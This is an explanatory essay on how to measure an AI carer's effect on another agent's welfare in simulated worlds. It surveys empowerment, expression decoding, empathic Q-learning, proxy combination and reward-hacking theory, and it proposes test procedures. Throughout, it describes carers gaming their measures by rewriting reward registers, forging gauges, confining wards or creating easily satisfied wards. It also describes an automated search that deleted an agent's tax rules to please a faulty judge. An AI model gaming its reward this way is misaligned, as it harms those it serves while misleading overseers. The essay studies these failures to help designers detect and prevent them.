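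They disagree most sharply about a person who wants to die. A commenter, JenniferRM, imagines deciding after 500 years of adventures that she has had enough of life. An AI devoted to her empowerment would refuse to let her die, because death would leave her with no power at all. Cannell agrees that it would refuse, and counts this in the measure's favour. He describes a happy man named Bob who becomes suicidal when a cosmic ray causes a brain tumour. The earlier Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and the later Bob would probably accept a cure. The argument is persuasive for Bob, whose wish to die comes from an illness, but JenniferRM's example involves no illness or sudden change. Another commenter points out that euthanasia is legal in several countries and can be the right choice.

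Even if Cannell is right about people who may live for centuries, his argument applies to much less in a small simulation. The ward in the garden lives for ten steps, so nearly everything it could want is short-term, and for short-term wants Cannell would rely on learned values. A designer who chose empowerment because the ward's values were unknown would still have to learn them.

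## Reading welfare from outward signs

A carer needs evidence to find out what a ward values, or even whether it is hungry. A simulator can copy the ward's energy into the carer's observations at every step. Outside the simulation nobody can supply that number, so the carer has to rely on what it can see and hear, such as the ward's face, posture, movements and cries.

The designer has to decide separately what the carer observes and what its reward depends on. Suppose the ward in the garden has a lamp on its back that dims as its energy falls. A carer that observes the ward's true energy learns when to bring food, but it doesn't learn to read the lamp, so it wouldn't know when to bring food if it could see only the lamp. If the carer sees only the lamp but its reward depends on the true energy, it has to learn what the lamp indicates, because it gets more reward by feeding the ward at the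 right time. If the reward depends on the lamp instead of the true energy, the carer learns to keep the lamp bright, whether by feeding the ward or by replacing the bulb. A carer that learns from real people is usually in this last position, because its designer has no direct measure of their welfare to base the reward on.

### Learning from one's own face

Yoshida and Man ran an experiment of this last kind, using two of the worlds in which the simulator had previously supplied the ward's energy level. In this experiment, each agent displays an "emotional expression", a list of five numbers that the other agent can see. A small neural network with random, fixed weights computes the expression from the agent's energy, and both agents have the same network.

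The carer trains a second network, the decoder, to recover energy from expression. It uses its own past states, for which it has the true energy, and training reduces the average of (decoded energy − true energy)² over them. The carer then applies the decoder to the ward's expression. In the corridor, a coupled carer's drive includes the square of the ward's decoded energy in place of the ward's true drive.

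As before, some carers were coupled to the ward, some only observed it, and some did both. The observing carers received either the raw expression or the decoded energy. Yoshida and Man also repeated every version with a decoder left at its random starting weights. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived in the corridor, with 95% intervals over 20 runs.

| What the carer has | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
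|---|---|---|
| Observation only (raw expression) | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Observation only (decoded energy) | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling and raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupling and decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

An unfed ward lasts about 333 steps in this world, so the carers that only observed did little or nothing for it. With a trained decoder, coupled carers kept both agents alive six to eight times as long. A carer can therefore learn to feed a ward whose energy it never sees, at least when the two have identical faces.

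### Good results from a bad reading

With coupling alone, the untrained decoder still gave 1,628 steps, and its interval (833 to 2,423) overlaps the trained decoder's (1,589 to 2,705). Training made a clearer difference when the carer also observed the ward. Yoshida and Man did not expect an untrained decoder to help at all, and it didn't in the simpler food-sharing world. They suggest that the corridor's continuous energy scale may explain why it helped there.

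The squared drive is one possible explanation. Suppose the ward's energy is −0.5 and a meal raises it to −0.4. The table shows four decoders, three of which are wrong.

| What the decoder reports | Reading before and after the meal | Estimated drive | Where the carer tries to keep the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true energy | −0.5, −0.4 | 0.25 → 0.16 | At 0, its set point |
| −2 × the true energy | 1.0, 0.8 | 1.00 → 0.64 | At 0, its set point |
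| The true energy + 0.5 | 0, 0.1 | 0 → 0.01 | At −0.5, half starved |
| The true energy + 1 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.25 → 0.36 | At −1, where it dies |

The second decoder reads a starving ward as badly overfed, but the carer still feeds it, with four times the incentive. With the third decoder, the ward is hungry all its life but survives to the end of the episode. Only the fourth leads to an early death. If random networks produce a mixture of such cases, some runs should last long and others should fail quickly. The wide intervals are consistent with this, since ±795 over 20 runs implies a standard deviation of around 1,700 steps, which is more than the average.

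Long survival therefore doesn't show that the carer reads the ward correctly. The simulator holds the ward's true energy, so the designer can check the carer's reading by comparing the decoded value with the true one at every step. Sanyal's carer stopped helping when it received a shuffled signal. That is compatible with these results if the shuffled signal no longer followed the ward's energy, because a random but fixed decoder still gives a reading that changes whenever the energy does.

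A decoder can also fail because it learns only from energies that the carer has had. If a carer always stayed at its set point of 0, a decoder that output 0 for every expression would make no errors in training, but it would then classify every ward as content. Carers in the corridor presumably went hungry often enough during training to avoid this.

### A ward with another body

Yoshida and Man justify the shared network by the similarity of animals within a species, and they did not vary the expressions or set points between agents. If the ward's face worked differently from the carer's, the carer's decoder would turn the ward's expressions into more or less arbitrary numbers, even if it read the carer's own expressions well. Judging roughly by the results for the untrained decoder, some wards would do well by luck and others would starve.

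A ward may also have a need that the carer lacks, such as thirst. The decoder's only output is an energy level, so it converts a thirsty expression into some level of energy, and the carer may bring food to a ward that needs water.

A difference in set point is harder to notice, because every reading can be correct. Suppose the carer in the garden has a set point of 3 and reads the ward's energy correctly, but assumes the ward's set point is also 3 when it is 5. The table gives the summed squared deviation over ten steps, counting a dead ward's energy as 0. FAMINE is the plan with an open door and one large meal every fifth step.

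| Plan | Judged by the ward's set point of 5 | Judged by the carer's set point of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| CONFINE | 0 | 40 |
| HELP | 5 | 25 |
| FAMINE | 60 | 20 |
| LEAVE ALONE | 180 | 60 |

The carer picks FAMINE and ranks the three plans that keep the ward alive in exactly the wrong order. A ward at its proper level looks overfed to this carer. If it could choose the size of every meal, it would hold the ward at 3 for life. Counting the steps the ward lived would not reveal the mistake, and neither would checking the accuracy of the carer's readings.

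### Changing places

Some methods skip the reading of internal states and have the carer ask how it would fare in the ward's position. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built a carer that learns two value functions. One, Q, estimates its own future reward in the ordinary way. To train the other, which guides its actions, the carer constructs an imaginary state in which the two agents have swapped places, and applies Q to that as well:

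target = β × [r + γ max Q(next state)] + (1 − β) × γ max Q(next state, agents swapped)

Here β is the carer's selfishness, and max means that the carer assumes the best available action.

In the first world, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays in operation, and when the two collide, their positions determine which of them gets hurt. Selfish robots hurt the cat more often, which made it easier for them to survive, because a hurt cat leaves the room and the cat was the only danger there. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without hurting the cat. In the second world, a robot and a human collect nine batteries. Each agent's first battery is worth 1 to it, its second 0.9, and so on. The two agents' rewards were most equal at β = 0.5, and at β = 0.25 the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

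Projection works here because the designers made the human value batteries on the same scale as the robot and made the cat vulnerable to the same collisions. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, which would not be good for a cat. They suggest projecting only harms, since physical damage is bad for many kinds of agent, while tastes differ even between two people. They also suggest rewarding the carer for visiting situations it has seen others in, so that it has some experience to project.

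A carer that imagines itself in the ward's place also credits the ward with its own abilities. Suppose the carer earns 1 for each step it spends in the garden, lives forever, and has γ = 0.9, so that being in the garden is worth 10 to it. If it imagines being in the den with the door shut, it values that position at 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it can open the door and reach the garden after losing one step. For the ward, which can't open the door, the same position is worth 0. A carer that reasons this way will see little harm in CONFINE.

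*EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that the ward wants what the carer wants. The paper gives the example of someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice, but can understand another person's pleasure in liquorice by imagining that it is chocolate. Similarly, the carer learns a network that rewrites the ward's situation. Training encourages the network to alter the situation as little as possible while producing one in which the carer would act as the ward did. The carer then evaluates the rewritten situation with its own value function. A person can inspect the rewritten situation to see what the carer has assumed.

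In one simulated world, each agent collects pellets of its own colour, and the carer can open a door for the ward by stepping on a button, but loses 1 point for doing so. The network learned to repaint the ward's pellets in the carer's colour and to replace the carer's own pellets with bare floor, because the ward ignored them. Carers that used the network often opened the door. In a layout where the button lay in front of the door, the network sometimes mistakenly turned the button into a pellet, apparently because the ward kept walking that way.

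The method needs a record of what the ward did in each state, so it has the same difficulties as any attempt to infer wants from choices. The two agents must also be similar enough, because the ward may want something that has no equivalent for the carer. And the method puts the ward's rewards on roughly the carer's scale, which amounts to assuming that liquorice matters to the ward about as much as chocolate matters to the carer. Fischer and Sebo's example of the elephant and the ant shows why that assumption may be wrong.

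Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, proposes a version for language models. Hewson defines kindness as the motivation to maximise the future rewards of every individual the model knows of, and assumes that other people's rewards and behaviour have much in common with the model's own. In a conversation, the model can easily be put in the other person's place. The program swaps the names on the messages, the model predicts how the other person will reply, and training uses the reward that this person would have received. Hewson reports no experiments and does not settle how to infer that reward, which is what a designer most needs to know. The transcript also contains only what the person typed, so someone who writes "I'm fine" while crying produces the same transcript as someone who is fine.

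### Learning from a teacher's approval

A carer could instead rely on a third party who already knows what is good for the ward. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) study a learner that trains a network to predict its teacher's rewards. After the teacher leaves, the learner uses those predictions as its reward. (They call the teacher a "caregiver", but the learner eventually does the caring.)

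In their test of helping, a boulder blocked the ward's path to a green square, and the teacher rewarded the carer when the ward got there. After the teacher left at 2,400 episodes, carers without the internal model soon stopped moving boulders, while those with it kept helping in new layouts. The carers didn't have to read the ward's state or assume that it resembled their own, because the teacher had made the judgement for them.

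The carer then depends on the accuracy of its internal model. In a simpler task, in which an agent had to reach a goal square itself, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained this model on a twelfth of the usual data. Once the teacher was no longer there to correct it, the agent found loops that the model wrongly scored as good. Its self-assigned reward rose while it reached the goal less and less often. More data would have helped, since each doubling cut the model's error about tenfold.

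If a teacher's rewards fit more than one goal, more rewards of the same kind won't show the carer which goal is meant. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a teacher might naturally reward the carer as soon as it has moved the boulder, since its part is then over. The carer would then learn that moving boulders is the goal. In the garden, a teacher who approves whenever the ward is outdoors, and who leaves after the fourth step, will have rewarded HELP and LEAVE ALONE equally.

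### The pointers problem

A decoder needs a defined target, such as energy, which is a variable in the program. The carer has an energy variable too, and the designer knows that the two mean the same thing. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* discusses what happens without that agreement. People infer most of what they care about from their sense data, as they infer a friend's happiness from a smile. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. People want the friend to be happy and not just to look happy, since someone can smile without being happy. But "happiness" is a variable in their own model of the world, and another agent's model may contain nothing that corresponds to it.

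Wentworth's extreme case is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions because there are no ghosts, but with a more accurate model it will find no ghosts to make happy. He thinks many concepts are easier. Trees, for example, form a repeating pattern that any agent that predicts the world well has a reason to notice, so "tree" probably has a counterpart in very different minds.

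He also describes what happens when an AI settles for people's estimates. It shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if the pictures show mass graves, but doesn't notice killings the pictures leave out. The AI concludes that people mainly want mass killings kept out of the news.

In the comments on the essay, one reader expects a highly capable AI to understand English well enough to know what people mean, which would locate the right variables. Wentworth replies that the designer still has to find where the AI represents that meaning and tie its training to it. He gives the example of an AI that maximises how often somebody presses a button. If the AI is told that the person will press it in return for a fusion generator design, it may understand the request perfectly and still deliver a design whose side effects are discovered only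 after the button press.

A simulation with labelled variables hides most of this problem. Yoshida and Man's decoder has to recover a number, but the designers had already decided that the number exists, that it is called energy, and that low values are bad. A hungry person has blood sugar, a stomach, fat reserves and a feeling of hunger, which can conflict. A designer could bring the problem back by replacing the ward's energy with two hundred unlabelled numbers that jointly determine whether the ward can move and when it dies. The test would be whether the carer discovers what the ward needs.

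The ward in the garden can also care about something that does not exist. Suppose its program contains a false belief that a bird lives in the garden and a wish for the bird to be well fed. The carer could write "fed" next to the bird in the ward's memory, scatter seed that nothing will eat, or show the ward that there is no bird. Even if the carer could read the ward's memory perfectly, it could not tell from that alone which of these serves the ward. Another commenter on the essay argues that the answer should come from how people would endorse handling such discoveries, since they have long experience of finding that something they valued does not exist, but the ward has no such experience to draw on.

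### False faces

A carer whose reward depends on the ward's lamp can tamper with the lamp, as it could with the energy gauge. It can also leave the lamp alone and change how the ward behaves. If the ward controls its own lamp and the carer brings meals only while the lamp is bright, the ward will learn to look well by keeping the lamp bright even when it is hungry.

In a simulation, the designer can remove the incentive to fake the lamp by showing the carer only the lamp but basing the carer's reward on the ward's true energy. Faking the lamp then gains the carer nothing and deprives it of information. For human wards, the nearest substitute is an occasional check that is too expensive to make all the time, such as a blood test. If faking saves the carer 1 unit of effort per step and a reliable check happens on one step in fifty, the penalty for a fake must exceed 50 units to deter faking.

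The ward can also deceive the carer, although the wards in Yoshida and Man's experiment could not, because a fixed network produced their expressions. Suppose two wards with energy levels of 2 and 4, and set points of 5, compete for a meal worth 2 units. The meal reduces the squared distance from the set point by 8 for the hungrier ward and by 0 for the other, which goes from 1 unit too low to 1 unit too high. If both learn to look as hungry as possible, the carer can only guess which is hungrier, and the expected reduction falls to 4.

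One remedy is to attach a penalty to begging. Any penalty above 0 and below 8, in the same units, would deter the better-fed ward but not the hungry one, though the hungry ward would then have to bear the penalty to be believed. Bussmann and colleagues suggest letting the other agent signal when it has suffered a large loss, so that the carer can learn where its projections fail. Those signals would need similar protection against false claims.

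However, a ward that exaggerates its hunger isn't always gaming the carer. In the earlier example, the carer has a set point of 3 and the ward has a set point of 5. If the ward always looks 2 units hungrier than it is, the carer sees a 3 exactly when the ward is at 5, and feeds it correctly. A carer that learned to discount the exaggeration would underfeed the ward again. To tell this ward from a greedy one, the designer has to know its set point, which its face doesn't show.

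## Combining measures and testing them under optimisation

On every measure in the garden, a bad plan comes first or ties for first, but it isn't always the same plan. REWRITE comes first on total reward, CONFINE comes first on energy, and LEAVE ALONE ties with HELP on rooms. A designer might therefore combine all the measures, so that a plan has to do well in several ways. Whether this works depends on the rule used to combine them.

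### Weights, minimums and floors

The simplest rule is a weighted sum. With every weight at 1 and the energy deviation subtracted, HELP gets the highest score, 10 − 5 + 10 + 2 = 17. The table shows the results of changing only the weight on reward, and of using two other rules.

| Rule | HELP | CONFINE | REWRITE | LEAVE ALONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, every weight 1 | 17 | 11 | 1 | −43 |
| Sum, reward weight 2 | 27 | 11 | 51 | −38 |
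| Sum, reward weight 0.2 | 9 | 11 | −39 | −47 |
| Lowest measure, each rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total reward, with a floor of two rooms | 10 | ruled out | ruled out | 5 |

HELP wins the sum only while the weight on reward is between 0.4 and 1.4. Below that range the carer picks CONFINE, and above it REWRITE. If the other weights change too, REWRITE wins whenever

40 × reward weight > 50 × energy weight + 5 × steps weight + rooms weight

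where the numbers are the differences between HELP and REWRITE in the original table.

The designer sets the weights, but the carer chooses what to write in the register. If it writes 20 a step instead of 10, REWRITE wins at any reward weight above 0.62. If it writes more than 30 a step, no reward weight makes HELP win, because any weight low enough to stop REWRITE from winning is also low enough for CONFINE to win.

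The worst-measure rule scores a plan by its lowest score on any measure. To make the measures comparable, each one runs from 0 for the worst of the four plans to 1 for the best in the table. CONFINE, REWRITE and LEAVE ALONE each come last on at least one measure, so they all score 0. HELP scores 0.2, because its reward of 10 is a fifth of REWRITE's 50.

Under this rule, a huge number in the register can't make up for starvation. But the carer will put all its effort into whichever measure is lowest. For HELP, the lowest measure is reward, and only because REWRITE stretched the scale. A carer that could combine plans would therefore feed the ward, open the door and then write to the register. The rule also fails when nothing can raise the lowest measure. If the door jams shut, every plan scores 0 on rooms, so the carer has no reason to feed the ward. The designer can fix this by breaking ties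 on the next-lowest measure, then the one after that.

Alternatively, the carer can maximise one measure while keeping the others above floors. A floor of two rooms rules out both REWRITE and CONFINE, and HELP then beats LEAVE ALONE whichever of the other measures the carer maximises. Requiring the ward to live ten steps instead still allows CONFINE, and requiring a total reward of at least 1 still allows REWRITE, but the two requirements together allow only HELP. A floor can be too strict. If the designer allows an energy deviation of at most 4, HELP fails and only CONFINE passes. Adding the two-room floor would then rule out every plan, so the designer has to decide which floor to relax first.

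### Terms that level off

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), simulated agents have several needs, and the resources for them lie in different places. An agent that stays where one resource is plentiful meets that need while its others go unmet. If a designer added up a ward's stores of food and water, a carer could raise the score by piling up food while the ward went thirsty. One remedy is to make each resource's term in the sum level off or fall once the ward has enough of it.

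Pihlakas (2024) built a set of benchmarks on this principle in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*. (Joel Pyykkö co-authored the early versions, and Pihlakas alone wrote the latest, from November 2025.) The eight main environments are small grids where agents eat, drink, avoid danger, collect gold and silver, and share food. Food and water have a healthy range, and an agent loses points for going below or above it. Gold and silver have no upper limit, but each extra coin can count for less than the last.

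Pihlakas gives several reasons for avoiding unbounded terms. Too much of a biological good harms the need it serves. Bounded goals also reduce the incentive for extreme measures, since an agent gains nothing from them once it has reached its target. And a plain sum treats goods as perfect substitutes, so that enough gold makes up for thirst, whereas many goods are closer to complements, like left and right shoes. Safety goals can act as soft constraints that an agent may trade off a little, with a penalty that grows exponentially as the deviation increases.

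In the garden, suppose the designer caps the ward's total reward at 10, the most it can honestly earn in ten steps. REWRITE then ties with HELP on reward and scores lower on every other measure, so no set of positive weights ranks it first. The cap doesn't stop CONFINE from ranking first when the weight on reward is below 0.4.

According to Pihlakas, gaming "should not be possible" in these environments because the scoring has several levelling-off terms. These terms plausibly stop an agent from piling up one score to make up for neglecting another. But in the food-sharing environment, an agent earns a cooperation point each time it lets the other eat, with no penalty for overeating. Used as a measure of the other agent's welfare, this score counts meals instead of hunger, so a carer could raise it by overfeeding. Levelling off also doesn't stop a carer from forging a reading at its ideal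 value, as when a carer froze the energy gauge at 5.

Bounded terms may be harder to learn from. On a task that only rewarded eating, a standard algorithm called DQN scored about 19.9 after roughly a million training steps, matching a program of handwritten rules. When food had a healthy range, DQN scored about −91, no better than moving at random, while the handwritten rules scored 8.2.

Language models can also fail at such tasks. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, text versions of similar problems in runs of 100 steps. Both could usually hold one variable near its target. With two variables, they often succeeded at first but then drove one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini ended 10,978 units above a target of 100. The penalty outside the healthy range was ten times the deviation, so the model was losing over 100,000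 points a step to gain a few hundred at most.

In another task, the model divided ten units a step between two goals with logarithmic rewards. Claude 3.5 Haiku raised one goal's total to 1,076 and left the other at 154. Its last ten units added about 0.9 to the score, but would have added about 6.3 if given to the neglected goal. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions, or may have learned to put everything into one goal because they were trained on plain sums of rewards. The researchers ran only ten trials per model and task, report no overall failure rates, and used models that developers have since replaced with much stronger ones.

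These failures aren't gaming, because they lowered the models' scores. The distinction helps a designer locate the fault when the ward gets worse off. If the score falls, the measure is working correctly and the carer is at fault, but if it rises, the measure is at fault.

### Making more wards

When there are several wards, the designer also has to combine their welfare. Adding it up can reward the carer for making new wards that are easy to satisfy.

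Suppose the carer has 10 units of food for the ten steps, and the door is open. It can give everything to the original ward, which scores 10. Or it can create ten small wards that each use 0.1 units a step and whose registers show 1 wherever they are. Feeding these scores 10 × 10 = 100, and the original ward adds 5 before it starves.

| Rule | Feed the original ward | Feed ten small wards |
|---|---|---|
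| Total reward | 10 | 105 |
| Average per ward | 10 | 9.5 |
| Worst-off ward | 10 | 5 |
| Original ward only | 10 | 5 |

Using the average protects the original ward here, but only by a small margin. If the small wards' registers showed 2 per step, the average would be 18.6 and the carer would let the original ward starve.

Pihlakas hopes that bounded goals will prevent "utility monsters". Robert Nozick imagined these as beings that gain so much more from every resource than anyone else that a carer maximising total welfare would give them everything. A bound limits how much one ward can absorb, but a carer could still raise the total by adding wards, and terms with diminishing returns can strengthen that incentive. If the designer counts the square root of each ward's reward, one ward with a reward of 10 counts for about 3.2, while ten wards with a reward of 1 each count for 10 in total.

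The reward's arbitrary zero matters here too. If the designer subtracts 2 from every reward, each small ward earns −1 a step and the carer won't make any. A carer that minimises total drive won't make any either, because a new ward can only add to the total. It might also prevent births that the wards want.

The designer can avoid both incentives by fixing the list of wards at the start and keeping the dead on it. But the measure then excludes wards born later, so the carer could starve a newborn to feed a ward on the list. The designer could add newborns that the carer had no part in creating, but a carer that controls the food supply affects which wards live to breed.

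### When a proxy is safe to maximise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines when optimising a proxy can work against the true reward. For a given environment and set of policies, a proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Ties don't count, so an unhackable proxy may score a good policy and a better one equally.

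In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. In this example, a proxy can safely leave out rooms if their combined value is no greater than that of any single room it includes.

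Such proxies are much harder to find when the agent has more freedom. If the agent can use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same score. Skalse and colleagues prove this for worlds with finitely many states and actions. The result also holds if the agent only uses policies that are nearly optimal, or only ones with almost no randomness.

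We can see why in the garden. Suppose the plans are really worth 10 for HELP, 4 for CONFINE, 3 for LEAVE ALONE and 0 for REWRITE. Steps lived is then an unhackable measure, since it never ranks a worse plan above a better one. Now suppose the carer can also take a gamble that has a 70% chance of HELP and a 30% chance of REWRITE. On average, the gamble is worth 7 and the ward lives 8.5 steps. CONFINE is worth only 4, but the ward lives 10 steps, so the measure ranks CONFINE above the gamble.

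The general argument for policies that can gamble in this way works similarly. By changing the odds between the best policy and the worst, the carer can produce any value in between. By true value, CONFINE is as good as a 40% chance of HELP, and by steps lived it is as good as a 100% chance. Any gamble between those two points, such as 70%, reverses the ranking. The only way to avoid every reversal is for the proxy and the true reward to match each policy to the same gamble, which means that they rank all policies alike. (Policies that can't commit to one gamble at the start need a longer proof.)

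Skalse and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for agents with a finite set of policies. If at least two of the policies behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. A carer choosing from a short list of plans can therefore be safe with an imperfect measure. But a designer would need to know the true ranking of the plans to be sure that a given measure is safe.

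Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. A single small reversal in how a proxy ranks two policies makes it hackable, even if no training run would ever reach those policies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise warns that reducing a rich objective to a single score doesn't prove that hacking will happen. Hacking also requires an optimiser that can exploit the score's errors. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular carer will exploit them.

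### What more optimisation does

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran such experiments in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. The title refers to an observation by the economist Charles Goodhart, often put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The researchers generated many small worlds, each with a random true reward and a series of proxies that blended it with another random reward, then optimised each proxy harder and harder. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

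They explain this geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. Together the points fill a shape with flat faces and corners, and each reward corresponds to a direction. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than a right angle apart, moving in the proxy's direction usually raises the true reward too. But once the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and a move that raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

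One remedy is to stop optimising early. Karwowski and colleagues prove that their stopping rule prevents the true reward from falling, but the designer has to supply a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. They also found the problem less severe in short-sighted agents. They describe related experiments in which Gao and others trained language models against a learned reward and saw a similar rise and fall, which was less steep when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

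Another remedy is to prepare for several possible true rewards at once. Karwowski and colleagues derive a method that maximises the worst case, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against all the proxies that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward. Such caution can have odd results. If the designer of the garden knows only that the right weight on reward lies between 0.2 and 2, HELP's sum could be as low as 9, while CONFINE's is 11 whatever the weight. A carer that maximises the worst case will therefore lock the door.

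A single scoring error can do a lot of damage when a search is optimising the score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic search that rewrote an agent's instructions to raise its score. One bad label penalised the agent for correctly flagging missing tax clauses. Without the search, that label would have produced only one wrong number, but the search deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised its score and made its work worse.

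*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) concludes from research on proxies that the gap between a proxy and true quality widens as optimisation pressure increases, and that this gap is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. A designer can therefore test a measure without working out the carer's motives.

### A test procedure

The tests below go roughly from the simplest to the most demanding, and each needs many trials. Pihlakas saw agents that did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%. At that rate, a designer who runs ten trials has a 40% chance of seeing at least one such failure, and needs 59 trials for a 95% chance.

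The designer should first vary the true quantity and its gauge separately. The two agree in normal operation, so data from normal runs can't show which one the measure depends on. If the designer sets the ward's energy to 1 and the gauge to 5, the squared shortfall should be 16, but a measure that depends on the gauge will give 0. With energy at 5 and the gauge at 1, the shortfall should be 0, but the same measure will give 16. In Yoshida and Man's two-dimensional world, the designer could lower a ward's energy without changing its expression. A measure based on the decoded expression will fail this test because the decoder receives only the expression. The designer then has to protect the expression from interference or read the energy directly.

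The next step is to shuffle the ward's signal, as Sanyal did, and train the carer again. If the ward still does just as well by some other measure, the original measure fails the test, because it wasn't responsible for the good results. For example, the carer may be feeding the ward only because the ward's death ends the episode. The designer should mix readings from different runs, because shuffling the order within a run leaves a sum such as total energy deviation unchanged, which could make a sound measure look irrelevant.

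The designer then searches for plans that score high on the measure but low on a held-out measure, which was not used in training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines the "proxy gap" as the true objective minus the proxy. Nobody can calculate this gap for a ward, but the held-out measure can take the place of the true objective.

In the garden, a designer can test the sum with every weight at 1, which HELP won, by holding out the number of steps the ward really spends in the garden and letting the carer set the door, the meals and the register independently. This gives twelve plans, because the door can be open or shut, the register can be honest or rewritten, and the carer can provide no meals, 1 unit every step, or 2 units every second step. The highest-scoring plan opens the door, provides 1 unit every step and writes 10s in the register, for a score of 112. The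 same plan with the door shut comes second with 111, although the ward then spends no steps in the garden instead of ten. A designer who tried only the original four plans would have missed that the carer will keep the door shut if opening it takes effort worth more than 1 point.

In a larger world, the designer can train a separate optimiser to look for such plans, and should record both the score and the held-out measure throughout training. If the held-out measure rises and then falls while the score keeps rising, that is a warning sign. Good early results aren't very reassuring because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, simple, helpful behaviour can appear early in training and lead people to trust a proxy that later fails.

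The designer should then test the measure across a range of horizons and resource supplies, looking for settings where its ranking reverses. Franzmeyer and colleagues' carer blocked a corridor at one horizon and cleared it at another, and Sanyal's carer stopped helping when the metabolic load rose. In the garden, a four-step run can't distinguish HELP from LEAVE ALONE by reward, steps lived or rooms.

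A smaller food supply can reverse the ranking. If each meal under HELP shrinks from 2 units to 1, the ward's energy runs 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, and it dies at the end of step 9. Its summed squared deviation is 85, against 55 for LEAVE ALONE, so the measure now ranks LEAVE ALONE as better even though the ward starves four steps sooner. The sum with every weight at 1 also wrongly ranks LEAVE ALONE higher, at −43 against −65 for HELP. Counting a dead ward's energy as 0 through step 10 corrects the energy measure, which becomes 110 for HELP and 180 for LEAVE ALONE.

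Another test is to offer the ward an exit, such as a second door that it can open itself, leading to a garden with regular meals and no carer. If wards leave a plan that scores well more often than one that scores badly, the measure is missing something. A ward under CONFINE would leave at once, despite its perfect energy score. But a ward under LEAVE ALONE might stay, since it already has a garden and doesn't know that it will starve. A ward under REWRITE might also stay, if it has learned to from the 10s in the register. The ward also needs a chance to try the exit beforehand, because it may have learned to ignore doors during a long confinement. The designer should keep the exit rate out of the carer's score so that the carer doesn't gain by hiding the exit.

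The last test replaces the ward with a different kind of ward. Pihlakas similarly wants one agent model to perform well in every environment and in different bodies. The designer could try a ward that prefers the den, one whose rewards are a hundred times larger, and a dummy that has an energy variable but never does anything. A measure fails if it gives the first ward a low score for staying in the den, or if its total jumps when the rewards change scale but the ward's life doesn't. The dummy is a good check on the simplest measures, energy and steps lived. A fed dummy gets a perfect score on both, so a carer that maximised either across many wards might do best by filling the world with dummies.

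### Asking the wards

In all these tests, the designer decides what counts as doing well. Jacob Cannell's essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* suggests asking the other agents instead. (LOVE stands for "learning other's values or empowerment", and a simbox is a sealed simulation whose inhabitants don't know they are in one.) In Cannell's most ambitious version, agents with roughly human abilities grow up, cooperate and compete until one of them gains power over their world. It must then choose between giving up its own life to resurrect and empower all the others, and keeping its power permanently to their detriment.

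Panels of human judges with access to the agents' thoughts would score their behaviour. Cannell also proposes a more direct measurement. At the end, the experimenters would remove all the other agents from the simulation, or copy them, including those who had died, and let each one look over the possible worlds and choose which to return to. Cannell expects this to require few resources compared with running a whole world. He likens the method to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism in economics, which measures the effect of one participant's decision by how much better or worse off it leaves everybody else.

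This has advantages over a column in a table. The agents judge a whole course of events and can consider things the designer never thought to list. Information generally flows only out of the simulation, so the carer can't learn during its life how the others will answer.

The designers do learn the answers, though. If they keep only the carers whose wards answer favourably, they are optimising for favourable answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* observes that repeatedly keeping the highest scorers can be enough to exploit an evaluator's weakness, even if the optimiser doesn't represent that weakness. Many rounds of selection could favour carers that leave their wards content with very little, for instance by confining them until they no longer want to go out.

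To check for this, the experimenters could ask wards from different worlds the same question. If wards from CONFINE and wards from HELP both choose HELP, adaptation to confinement can't explain the result. If each ward chooses the world it came from, the result depends mostly on which wards voted.

Voting is also a problem when the carer can change how many agents exist. With one vote each, the ten small wards would outvote the original ward that starved to make room for them. If the carer prevented every birth, nobody would exist to vote against that world. Votes also don't measure how much each agent cares, so a mild preference counts as much as a desperate one. The economic mechanism works with amounts in a common unit, usually money, but a choice between worlds gives only a ranking.

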